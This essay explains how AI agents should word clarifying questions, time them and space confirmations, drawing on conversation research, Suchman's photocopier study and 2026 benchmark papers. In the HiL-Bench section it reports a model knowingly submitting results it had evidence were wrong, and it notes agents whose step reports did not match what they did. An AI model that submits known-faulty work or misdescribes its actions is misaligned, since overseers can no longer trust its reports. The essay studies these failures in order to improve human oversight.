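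- An open request, such as "Huh?", signals a problem without indicating where it is.
- A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about one part of what the speaker said.
- A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an understanding for the speaker to confirm.

When people ask for clarification, they tend to make the request as specific as they can. They mostly use an open request such as "Huh?" when they have had little chance to take in what the other person said. Open requests make up an estimated 39 percent of listeners' repair requests under ordinary conditions, 78 percent when there was noise during the turn, and 76 percent when the listener was busy with something else. People use far fewer open requests after a first attempt at repair has failed.

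The same thing happens in the earlier English recordings. When one speaker mentions a cousin who teaches "there", the listener asks "Where?", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?" The last guess is wrong, but it prompts the speaker to explain that "there" means a big university. Some people even stop halfway through a vague question and ask a more precise one instead.

The format also determines how the listener and speaker divide the work. "Huh?" takes the listener almost no effort but usually makes the speaker repeat everything. An offer takes the listener longer to put together, but the speaker can answer with "yeah". Dingemanse and colleagues measured each person's work by the length of what they said. In all the languages, the listener's share grew as the format became more specific. The question and answer together were on average about as long as the original turn, whichever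 format people used. A listener who asks a specific question therefore does work that the speaker would otherwise have to do.

### Wording an agent's question

Suppose that at 14:20 the agent writes: "Some of the customer records are ambiguous. Please clarify how to proceed." The engineer sees this on a phone during a meeting. The same question could take any of the three forms.

| Format | What the agent might write | What the engineer has to do |
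|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Some of the customer records are ambiguous. Please clarify how to proceed." | Find out which records and what is wrong with them, think of the possible solutions, choose one and explain it. |
| Restricted request | "6,000 customers appear twice, with different email addresses. Which address should I keep?" | Think of a rule for choosing between the addresses and write it down. |
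| Restricted offer | "6,000 customers appear twice, with different email addresses. I suggest keeping the newer address as the main one and saving the other as a backup. Is that right?" | Judge one proposal, then confirm or change it. |

The comparison with conversation is loose, because a listener who says "Who?" has had trouble with something the speaker said, whereas the engineer never mentioned duplicates. But the three questions still divide the work in the same way, and the case for the specific ones is stronger than in conversation. Two friends have roughly equal time to spend on a misunderstanding, but the agent can search the database in seconds, while the engineer has to leave the meeting to do it.

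The engineer is also further from the source of the trouble than a friend would be. "Huh?" works because it comes straight after the words that caused the problem. Dingemanse and colleagues estimate that open forms like "Huh?" accounted for only 16 percent of repairs when other talk had come in between. By 14:20, the engineer's instructions are twenty minutes old and a page long, so "Please clarify" could refer to any line of them.

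A good question starts with what the agent has understood and ends with what it still needs to know. The agent might write to an engineer: "I'm combining duplicate customers into one record each. 6,000 of them have two email addresses. I suggest keeping the newer one as the main address. Is that right?" The first sentence lets the engineer catch a mistake that the agent didn't know it was making. For example, many of the apparent duplicates may be couples who share an account, and their records shouldn't be combined.

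The agent should offer an address for the engineer to confirm only if it has a reason to prefer that address. The engineer can say yes in a second, and someone in a meeting is likely to do so without much thought, which would turn the agent's guess into a rule. If the agent has no reason to prefer either address, it should ask which one to keep and list the realistic choices, with what each would lose. People in conversation choose the most specific format they can, given what they have understood.

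The agent should use the open form only when it can't make out the instructions at all. Even then, it can usually narrow the question. If the engineer's page breaks off mid-line, "The instructions stop after 'do not copy'. What comes next?" is much easier to answer than "Your instructions are unclear."

There is little evidence that these formats have the same effects in work with language-model agents. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) reports a related user study, in which 33 people with programming experience worked with agents on real software problems. One agent had been trained to ask better questions, and participants rated the number it asked as about right in 79 percent of cases. They often complained that the two comparison models, GPT-5 and Seed-36B, asked too few. The trained agent asked more questions that were easy to answer, but also more that took effort,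 and the researchers note that extra clarification can make the work feel harder for the user. Because the study compared whole models, the ratings can't show how much the wording of the questions mattered.

### What the photocopier could detect

A well-worded question helps only when the agent has detected that something is missing. At 14:00 it had not detected that the closed accounts were a problem. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, studied what happens when neither the user nor the machine detects a misunderstanding. Her thesis, which became a book in 1987, examined a photocopier with a computerised help system that was supposed to guide new users step by step.

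The system first asked users what they wanted to copy and how. It matched their answers to a plan and showed the plan's instructions on a screen, one display at a time. It used sensors to detect when someone raised the document handler, closed a cover or selected an option on the screen. The designers assumed that people who were following the instructions were also following the plan, so each event would show how far they had got.

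Suchman filmed people using the machine for the first time. Some worked in pairs, so they told each other what they thought was going on. She set out each session in four columns: what users did that the machine couldn't detect, what they did that it could, what the machine showed them, and the designers' reasons for showing it. Nearly everything that made the users' behaviour understandable was in the first column. The machine had no access to their talk, pointing or puzzled looks at the screen. It couldn't detect whether there was a document on the glass, or whether they had just finished a similar job. Suchman compares the machine's limited view of its users to watching someone through a keyhole.

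The machine could detect only some of what its users did, but that was often enough for it to respond appropriately. One pair restarted a copying job because their original was too large for standard paper. The machine detected that the cover was still closed, so it skipped the steps they had already done and went straight to "Press the Start button". The users had expected this and noticed nothing unusual.

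Users ran into trouble when the same signal could mean two things. One instruction told them to slide the "document cover" to the left, but several instead closed the whole attachment for copying books. The sensors registered a closed attachment, and since the plan required an open one, the screen went back to the instruction for opening it. One pair took this for the next step and concluded that they had done the last one correctly. Others read it again and protested, "We did that." A human instructor would have seen their hands on the wrong lid. People also tend to rephrase an instruction when it fails the first time, but the machine showed the same words again. Some users recovered only by repeating the steps until one of them noticed the real cover.

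In another session, a pair wanted five copies of a bound document. The machine first made a single loose-leaf master, from which it would later print the five copies. One of them said aloud that they had got only one copy, and the other asked, "What do we do then?" The machine couldn't detect their worry, so the screen went on showing the next instruction, which made no sense to them because they thought the job had failed.

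Suchman also describes the reverse, in which users make a mistake that neither they nor the machine detects. Two people making four copies of an unbound document were supposed to load all the pages at once, but they loaded one page, got four copies of it, and replaced it with the second. The sensors registered only that there was paper in the document handler. When an instruction to remove the original appeared on the screen, the users took it as a step in copying page by page.

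A modern agent can learn much more about the user's situation than the photocopier could, because the engineer can write "we've done that already" and the model can use the information. But the agent still receives only messages, files and the results of its tool calls. If the engineer's team decided over lunch to leave closed accounts behind, the agent can't learn this from the database. The engineer also has limited information about what the agent is doing, since a progress bar at 30 percent looks the same whether the agent is copying the right accounts or the wrong ones.

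### Showing the agent's reading early

People can correct a misunderstanding only if they can see it, so an agent should show how it has interpreted a task before doing anything that is hard to undo. It should focus on the points where a different interpretation would change the work, such as what it will include or leave out and which system it will alter. Suchman reports a study by Cohen in which experts guided beginners through the assembly of a toy water pump. Over the telephone, the experts often asked the beginner to identify a part before saying what to do with it, but at a keyboard they usually went straight to the instruction unless a mix-up had already occurred. An agent working through text can add the identification step by giving the full name of the database it believes is live.

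Examples can reveal more than a description. After the test at 14:45, the agent could show three of the copied records beside the originals, including one closed account and one customer who appeared twice. An engineer who skimmed past "open and closed accounts alike" might well notice that the closed account belongs to a customer who left two years ago.

People may not take in a plan they are shown early. The photocopier had displayed an overview saying it would make a master copy first, but the pair who wanted five copies were still alarmed when they got one. An explanation is easier to use when it is repeated at the point where people need it. A message such as "This is the master copy; your five copies come next" would probably have reassured them.

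Clarification can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might get a suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the task required it to be in place within one.

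The people who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52 percent of the faulty answers without changes, while the other group accepted 39 percent. They were misled more often about matters the questions had covered, accepting 60 percent of answers with an error there and 43 percent of answers with an error elsewhere.

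This may be partly because the answers really did suit people better once the assistant had asked what they wanted. But that can't easily explain why people also pointed out fewer of the errors close to the questions, 23 percent against 37 percent. Zheng and colleagues compared asking with not asking, so their results don't show that any one format is better. They also used prepared answers about consumer decisions, and an engineer with customer data at stake might check more carefully.

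Still, the result suggests which parts of its work an agent should explain after the engineer replies. Suppose the engineer answers "keep the newer address", but the original instructions say never to drop an address that a customer uses to log in. If the agent reports only "I kept the newer address, as you asked", the engineer may stop checking. It would be better to write: "I kept the newer address for 5,600 customers. The other 400 log in with the older one, so I kept both. Is that what you want?"

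## When a question is worth asking

Even a well-worded question interrupts the person who has to answer it. At 14:20 in the migration, asking would draw the engineer's attention away from a meeting. The agent could instead guess which address to keep, and sometimes guessing is the better choice.

### Weighing a guess against a question

The standard way to decide when to ask goes back to *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz's rule was to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

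Some invented values illustrate the rule. Suppose that drafting a wanted appointment is worth 1, and so is leaving the user alone when they want nothing. Drafting an unwanted appointment is worth 0, and failing to draft a wanted one is worth 0.5. Asking is worth 0.9 either way, because it always takes a moment of the user's time. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, drafting has an expected value of p, doing nothing has 1 − 0.5p, and asking has 0.9. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 20 percent, ask when p is between 20 and 90 percent, and draft the appointment when p is above 90 percent. If the user is concentrating on other work and a question is worth only 0.7, LookOut should ask only when p is between 60 and 70 percent. Users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

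An agent with a task to finish can seldom do nothing, so it mainly has to compare guessing with asking. The expected loss from a guess is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by the time needed to fix the mistake. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure which address the engineer would keep. If a wrong guess would take 30 minutes to fix, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so a question that takes the engineer 1 minute is worth asking. If the fix would take only 5 minutes, the expected loss is 30 seconds, so the agent should guess and mention its choice in the next report. To skip a 1-minute question, the agent would have to be about 97 percent sure in the 30-minute case, but only 80 percent sure in the 5-minute case.

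The same guess can therefore be reasonable at one point in a run and reckless at another. If the agent guesses the wrong rule while testing on 1,000 copied records, it only has to run one more test. If it has already applied that rule to the live database, customers may miss messages about their accounts, and minutes of rework are a poor measure of that harm. This way of deciding whether to ask also applies only to missing information, so an agent that is 99 percent sure of the engineer's approval must still ask for it before writing to the live database.

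The calculation also depends on whether the agent's confidence matches its actual success rate. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analysed agents that hand a problem to a stronger model rather than to a person. He proved an upper limit on the loss from their bad decisions, and this limit rises as the gap between confidence and success rate widens. If an agent reports 90 percent confidence but is right only 60 percent of the time, a guess that would lose 5 minutes if wrong has an expected loss of 2 minutes, and the agent should have asked.

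Shaikh's rule also allows for a helper who makes mistakes. After finishing its own attempt, the agent should hand over if its confidence is below q − γ/L, where q is the probability that the helper is right, γ is the loss from handing over and L is the loss from an error. For an engineer who is always right, a 1-minute question and 30 minutes of rework give the same 97 percent threshold as before. If the engineer is answering on a phone during a meeting and gets such questions right only 90 percent of the time, the threshold drops to 87 percent, so an agent that is 90 percent sure should rely on its own guess.

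### Answers that would change nothing

An answer can remove a lot of an agent's uncertainty without improving its work. For example, the agent may have no idea why a company has two formats for customer numbers, but if it copies both unchanged, the reason makes no difference. Designers often have an agent ask questions until it is sure enough of what the user wants, which can lead it to ask questions whose answers don't help.

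*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how useful an answer would be. A language model lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answer in each case, and scores the action that would follow. The agent asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the question and answer. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. A model trained to ask clarification questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

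With this method, the agent also considers a third option, acting and letting the user correct the result. In a test with ambiguous factual questions, the agent asked less when simulated users could correct a wrong answer, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total. No other method in the comparison adapted this way. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked for less clarification as the researchers raised their reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer instead of deciding whether to ask.

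Relying on corrections works only if the person notices the mistake. The simulated users objected whenever an answer failed to meet their needs, but Zheng and colleagues found that real people often don't. A wrong email address in a customer record can look as plausible as the right one, so the agent shouldn't count on the engineer to spot the error.

Some questions are not worth asking because the user is the wrong source for the answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) considers a question valuable only if the answer is not already in the conversation, the agent cannot look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. If a customer has only one order, asking them to confirm which order they mean fails this test. Asking whether they would accept a particular replacement passes, since only they can decide.

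Zhang and colleagues scored the burden of each question on the user as one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. They tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. With no limit on questions, the models asked an average of 2.84 per session. Caps of one to three questions cut the burden by 36 to 73 percent, while the models kept 86 to 94 percent of their task score. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of burden as any other model.

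A cap is crude because an agent that has used up its questions must guess at the next gap, however serious. In these tests, the cap did not apply to steps that the shop's policy required, such as checking a customer's identity. A cap in the migration would need a similar exception for writes to the live database. Zhang and colleagues also had the model check each proposed question against a stored record of the user's earlier replies and its own findings. This cut the burden by another 13 percent with little loss of score, while checking questions without the record made the results worse. In a long run, the harness may have replaced the engineer's instructions with a summary, so an agent should reread the original page before asking a question the page may answer.

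### When an answer stops being useful

An answer can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, start from a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t), the value of information at time t, is the improvement that an answer brings at that time, and VOI(0) is its value at the start of the run. C(t) is the share of the agent's actions that already depend on the missing fact. At 16:10 in the migration, the agent has copied 150,000 of 400,000 records. If closed accounts are spread evenly among the records, the agent has already moved three-eighths of them, and the engineer's correction can prevent at most five-eighths of the mistake.

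The formula assumes that nobody can undo those actions. The agent in the migration can delete the closed accounts it copied, so a late correction is worth more than the formula allows. The formula also sets no lower limit. If a late answer makes an agent break something while rebuilding half-finished work, the answer could do more harm than good.

To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues took 84 task variants from three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), each with some necessary information removed. They disabled the agent's question tool and supplied the missing information themselves, in a user message that began with something like "By the way". The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the number of actions the model needed when it had full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions and with the information missing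 throughout. They tested four models in more than 6,000 runs, but used all four on only one benchmark.

The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. Goal information covers what the agent should deliver, input information covers where to find the data, and constraints are rules the result must follow. MCP-Atlas tasks involve using online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks involve repairing software.

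| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

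Goal information in MCP-Atlas lost its value fastest. When it arrived 10 percent of the way through a run, it was almost as good as having full instructions, and by 70 percent it made no difference. In one task, the user wanted data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". This meant a CSV file, but models that didn't know that produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When the clarification came halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

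The value of input information faded more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some of it themselves. When a task referred to "the customer database" without specifying the table, agents searched the tables until they found the right one.

These MCP-Atlas runs were 6 to 20 actions long, so "10 percent" means the first action or two. The goal result also rests on only 18 combinations of task and model. In SWE-Bench Pro, goal information that arrived 90 percent of the way through a run still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, success was so low even with full instructions that timing made little difference. The results support settling the goal before starting, but they don't show that a correction is useless after the first tenth of every run.

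The paper's results do not support the stronger claim in its abstract, that putting off any clarification beyond the midpoint "degrades performance below never asking at all". In MCP-Atlas, the success rate was 0.39 with late goal information and 0.40 with none, and in SWE-Bench Pro, late constraints still helped. The strongest evidence for the claim is also from MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25 when input information came 90 percent of the way through and 0.33 when it never came. That is a difference of about two in 28 combinations of task and model. So an engineer who remembers the closed accounts at 16:10 should still mention them.

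### How often models ask

Gulati and colleagues also gave three models a tool for asking questions and ran each for 100 sessions on the office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so they were not acting entirely on their own initiative. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through the run, and Claude asked its first at 50 percent.

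These sessions can't show that GPT-5.2 is an "over-clarifier", as the researchers call it. Every task had something missing, and GPT-5.2 asked nothing in 48 percent of sessions. Some of the gaps were harmless, so a few questions may have been unnecessary. To find out whether a model asks too much, researchers would also need tasks with nothing missing. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions, 3 percent compared with 11 percent.

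Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, ran a larger test. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries, with three to five gaps added to each. Each gap was information that was missing, ambiguous or in conflict with other instructions. For example, a query might ask for "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop had to be. The researchers chose gaps that an agent could neither guess nor look up, so it could complete a task only by asking about all of them. A language model played the person, answering questions about the gaps and replying "irrelevant question" to any others.

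The four leading models in the study completed 75 to 89 percent of tasks, averaged over the two fields, when they had all the information. When they had to judge for themselves whether to ask, they completed 4 to 24 percent.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it asks about. The formula is:

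Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of only 8 percent, so it scores 14.5 percent. An agent that finds the same four gaps with four questions scores 89 percent. One that asks a single good question and guesses the rest has perfect precision but a recall of 20 percent, so it scores 33 percent. Asking too much or too little lowers the score, but the stakes don't affect it. A gap that would ruin the live database counts the same as one that would misname a column, whereas Horvitz's rule would treat them very differently.

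Models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and carried on with false assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to get an answer. In 8 of the 20 database failures where Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong objective or made something up, it had clear evidence that its result was wrong but submitted it anyway, even though it could have asked for help.

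Asking every question at the start would not have solved the problem, because an agent often has to start work before it can discover what it doesn't know. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about the database tasks but not look at the databases, it found 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 61 percent when it could explore. This complicates the advice to ask early, but an agent can still explore before it commits to anything. In the migration, the agent found the duplicates by reading the records 45 minutes before it was ready to write to the live database, so a wrong assumption had done little damage.

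Training can improve this judgment. The researchers trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good behaviour. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received up to one point, equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one was therefore worth 0.55 points, so asking a question raised the expected reward if it had more than about a 15 percent chance of finding a gap. The penalty for wasting the person's time is fairly small, and a company whose engineers are very busy might want to increase it.

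*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also became better at asking about software, which suggests it learned something more general than which details database queries tend to omit.

Later models have closed much of the gap. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking as of December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored about 80 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38 there, compared with 24 percent in the original paper, so 38 is the better baseline for the newer scores. The scores appear to be rates of completed tasks, which a model could raise by asking many more questions. Still, an agent can complete these tasks only by asking about the gaps in them, so the best models must now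 be finding most of those gaps.

### Several agents and one person

Suppose the engineer has three agents working on different jobs that afternoon. A question from one now takes up the engineer's time, which the others may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent lacks one piece of information. In each period, an agent can either search existing records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes searches, interruptions, answers and delays.

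In the migration, the rule for duplicate addresses may be in an old policy document. An agent that has searched for it without success should become less hopeful, because each failure makes it likelier that nobody wrote the rule down. Let p be the probability that the rule is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

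q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the rule exists, the first k searches miss it, and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, either because there is no rule or because they all missed it.

Wang and colleagues work through a case with p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. The agent has no other work left and has already sent its question. Each period of delay adds a penalty of 1 unit, and so does an answer from the person. The person is available in half of all periods, so the average wait is two periods. A successful search therefore avoids 3 units of penalty, while a search adds 0.1.

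| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07 |

The agent should go on searching until it has failed five times, when another search is expected to save less than it takes, and then wait. How soon it should send the question depends on the penalty for interrupting. If the penalty is 1.5 units or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If it is 8 units, the agent should search three times before asking.

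Having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching for the answer takes time away from that work. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, while an otherwise identical agent with one piece of work left should ask immediately. Asking immediately raises the probability that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent, but it lowers the total cost. At 14:20 the agent still has to test the copying process, so it should send its question about the addresses straight away and carry on with the parts of the test that don't depend on the answer.

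If the agent then finds the rule in the policy document, it should withdraw the question. Otherwise the engineer may spend time on it while another agent waits for an answer that only the engineer can give. A late reply could also contradict the written rule after the agent has applied it. The option to withdraw helps even an agent working alone, because it can ask early and keep searching. In another of the paper's examples, this option lowers the expected cost from 3.60 to 3.55 units, although the person answers more often. The engineer may already have seen the notification, so it would help to replace the question with a short note, such as "No need to answer: the data policy says to keep the newer address."

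When several questions are waiting, it seems natural to give each one a priority based on its urgency and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score, worked out for each agent separately, always gives the best order. Their example has three agents with no other work, and a person who is always available:

- Agent A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 units per period, and has a 75 percent chance of finding its own answer with one search.
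- Agent B has a delay cost of 1 unit and a 10 percent chance of finding its own answer.
- Agent C has a delay cost of 0.5 units and can get its answer only from the person.

| Agents waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A's urgent question while B searches. B's search will probably fail, but making B wait another period does little harm. If C is waiting too, answering A first will probably leave both B and C in the queue. The person should then answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. Adding C reverses the best order, even though A and B are unchanged. An agent with information only about its own task can't work out this order, so something has to manage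 the questions from all of the engineer's agents together.

One method estimates how much each pair of agents would delay each other by competing for the person's time. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07 percent above the lowest possible and 18 to 31 percent below that of three simple rules, including always asking and searching once before asking. The method was also tested with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searching had a high cost, the method's cost was 11 percent lower than that of a similar method that ignored this competition. That figure comes from only ten cases and varied widely among them. When the person was always available, there was little or no difference.

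The model's agents never act on a guess, so it leaves out the choice that Horvitz's rule is about. It also assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know all the probabilities. In practice, an agent whose question is third in the queue could try its best guess on copied records, where a mistake would waste 5 minutes, and leave the question open until it needs to change the live database.

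## How often to stop for confirmation

An agent can use Horvitz's rule to decide whether a single question is worth asking. Over a long run, it also has to decide how often to stop for confirmation.

Some confirmation requests let the person check finished work for mistakes, while others ask permission to take the next step. A more accurate agent needs fewer checks but needs permission just as often.

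### Checking every step or only the end

Suppose an agent gets 5 percent of its steps wrong, and each mistake spoils everything that comes after it. The chance of n correct steps in a row is 0.95^n, which is 60 percent for 10 steps and 21 percent for 30. If the person looks only at the end of a 30-step run, about four runs in five will need repair. In a run that went wrong at step 2, 29 steps would have to be redone.

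Checking every step means redoing at most one step after a mistake, but the engineer has to be available 30 times. At ten seconds a check, the reading takes only five minutes in total. But because the checks are spread across the afternoon, the engineer could not spend it in a meeting, and in effect has taken the work back.

| Steps between checks | Checks in a 30-step run | Chance of no mistake between checks | Most steps to redo after a mistake |
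|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 95% | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 77% | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 60% | 10 |
| 30 | 1 | 21% | 30 |

### A model of when to check

To find the best spacing between confirmations, Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet (*When Should Users Check?*, 2026). Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. One of the agents let people take over at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look.

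People dealt with mistakes in much the same way across tasks. They checked whether the result looked right, and if it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning. They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step and waited while it redid everything from there. Of the 40 trials, 35 reached the diagnosis stage and 33 the correction stage. In five trials, people missed a mistake or could not find where it began.

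The agent's description of a step often did not match what it had done. In one case, its list of actions gave July 4 as the start date for a trip, while the screenshot showed July 9. An agent that asks a person to check its work should therefore show the actual result.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the person's expected time. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If every step has the same probability p of being right, the expected time from there to the end is:

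T(i, j) = C + p^(j−i) × V(j) + Σ p^(m−i−1) × (1 − p) × [(m − i)D + K + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, K the time to explain a correction, and R the time the agent takes to redo one step. V(j) is the lowest expected time remaining after the person confirms step j. The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j where the first mistake could be. The best schedule has the lowest total, and a program can find it by working backwards from the last step.

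For example, suppose inspecting a step takes 3 seconds, redoing one takes 10, and the agent makes its first mistake at step 3. If the person checks after step 5, they inspect three steps and the agent redoes three, which takes 39 seconds before counting the time to explain the correction. If the person checks only after step 12, the agent redoes ten steps and the total rises to 109 seconds. Each step in the model can also have its own success rate. In a simulated 16-step task with four unreliable steps in the middle, the best schedule had more checks there.

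The researchers then tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time with one check at the end | Time with intermediate checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 273 seconds | 225 seconds | 17% |
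| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 233 seconds | 216 seconds | 7% |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 314 seconds | 265 seconds | 16% |

Across the tasks, intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54 percent, from 265 seconds to 229. People spent more time confirming results but less time on diagnosis and repeated work. Each confirmation took 38 percent less time because there were fewer steps to review. In the survey afterward, 81 percent preferred the intermediate checks and 15 percent preferred a single check at the end.

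The time saved depended heavily on where the mistake was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early and by 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it went wrong late. Every run in the comparison contained a mistake, whereas at the assumed success rates about a third would have had none. Extra checks on a faultless run only take up time, so the average saving in practice would probably be smaller.

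The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions. Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checks at random, running each one 5,000 times. The best random schedule used as many checks as the model's schedule and took only slightly longer. A designer who can't estimate all the quantities in the formula could therefore get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

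### Fewer mistakes, fewer checks

The agents in this experiment made mistakes at 7 to 12.5 percent of steps. An agent that people can leave alone for hours must make far fewer mistakes or be good at fixing them. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that checking nearly every step was best when the success rate was 70 percent or lower, while a single check at the end was best at 99 percent.

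A rough formula extends this to longer runs. If the person checks every n steps, each step's share of the checking time is C/n. If the agent makes mistakes at a small rate e, a mistake leads on average to inspecting and redoing about half of the steps since the last check, which adds e × n × (D + R)/2 per step. The total is lowest when:

n = √(2C / (e(D + R)))

If it takes 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect and 10 to redo, the best spacing between confirmations is about 4 steps at an error rate of 9 percent, 12 steps at 1 percent and 39 steps at 0.1 percent. The spacing doubles only when the error rate falls to a quarter of its previous value. Confirmations should be closer together when mistakes take longer to undo.

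The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely at every step, which is often untrue. In the migration, the agent misunderstood which accounts to copy, so every batch was wrong. With a check after 39 batches, the engineer would have found the problem only once 195,000 records had been copied. The engineer should inspect the first batch closely, and later checks can be much further apart. One participant in the experiment described treating a new employee the same way. The model can produce such a schedule if its estimate of the agent's success rate starts low and rises as the person confirms more steps.

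The model also counts only time and assumes that people notice every mistake at a check. It has no term for harm such as a permanently deleted file or an email sent to the wrong customer. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's success rate.

### Where a pause should fall

A check-in can interrupt the person's own work as well as the agent's. Psychologists have found that people watching an activity divide it into units, such as opening a message and then copying text from it. Bailey and Konstan (2006) reasoned that the boundaries between units, called breakpoints, are good moments to interrupt because people have freed the mental resources they used for one unit and not yet committed them to the next.

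Adamczyk and Bailey tested this idea in *If Not Now, When?* (2004). They first showed 25 people videos of computer tasks and asked them to note the breakpoints. Agreement ranged from 60 to 80 percent. Sixteen other people then edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web, while a full-screen news alert interrupted them with a question. The alert came at a predicted good moment (such as just after an edit), a predicted bad one (such as during typing) or a random one.

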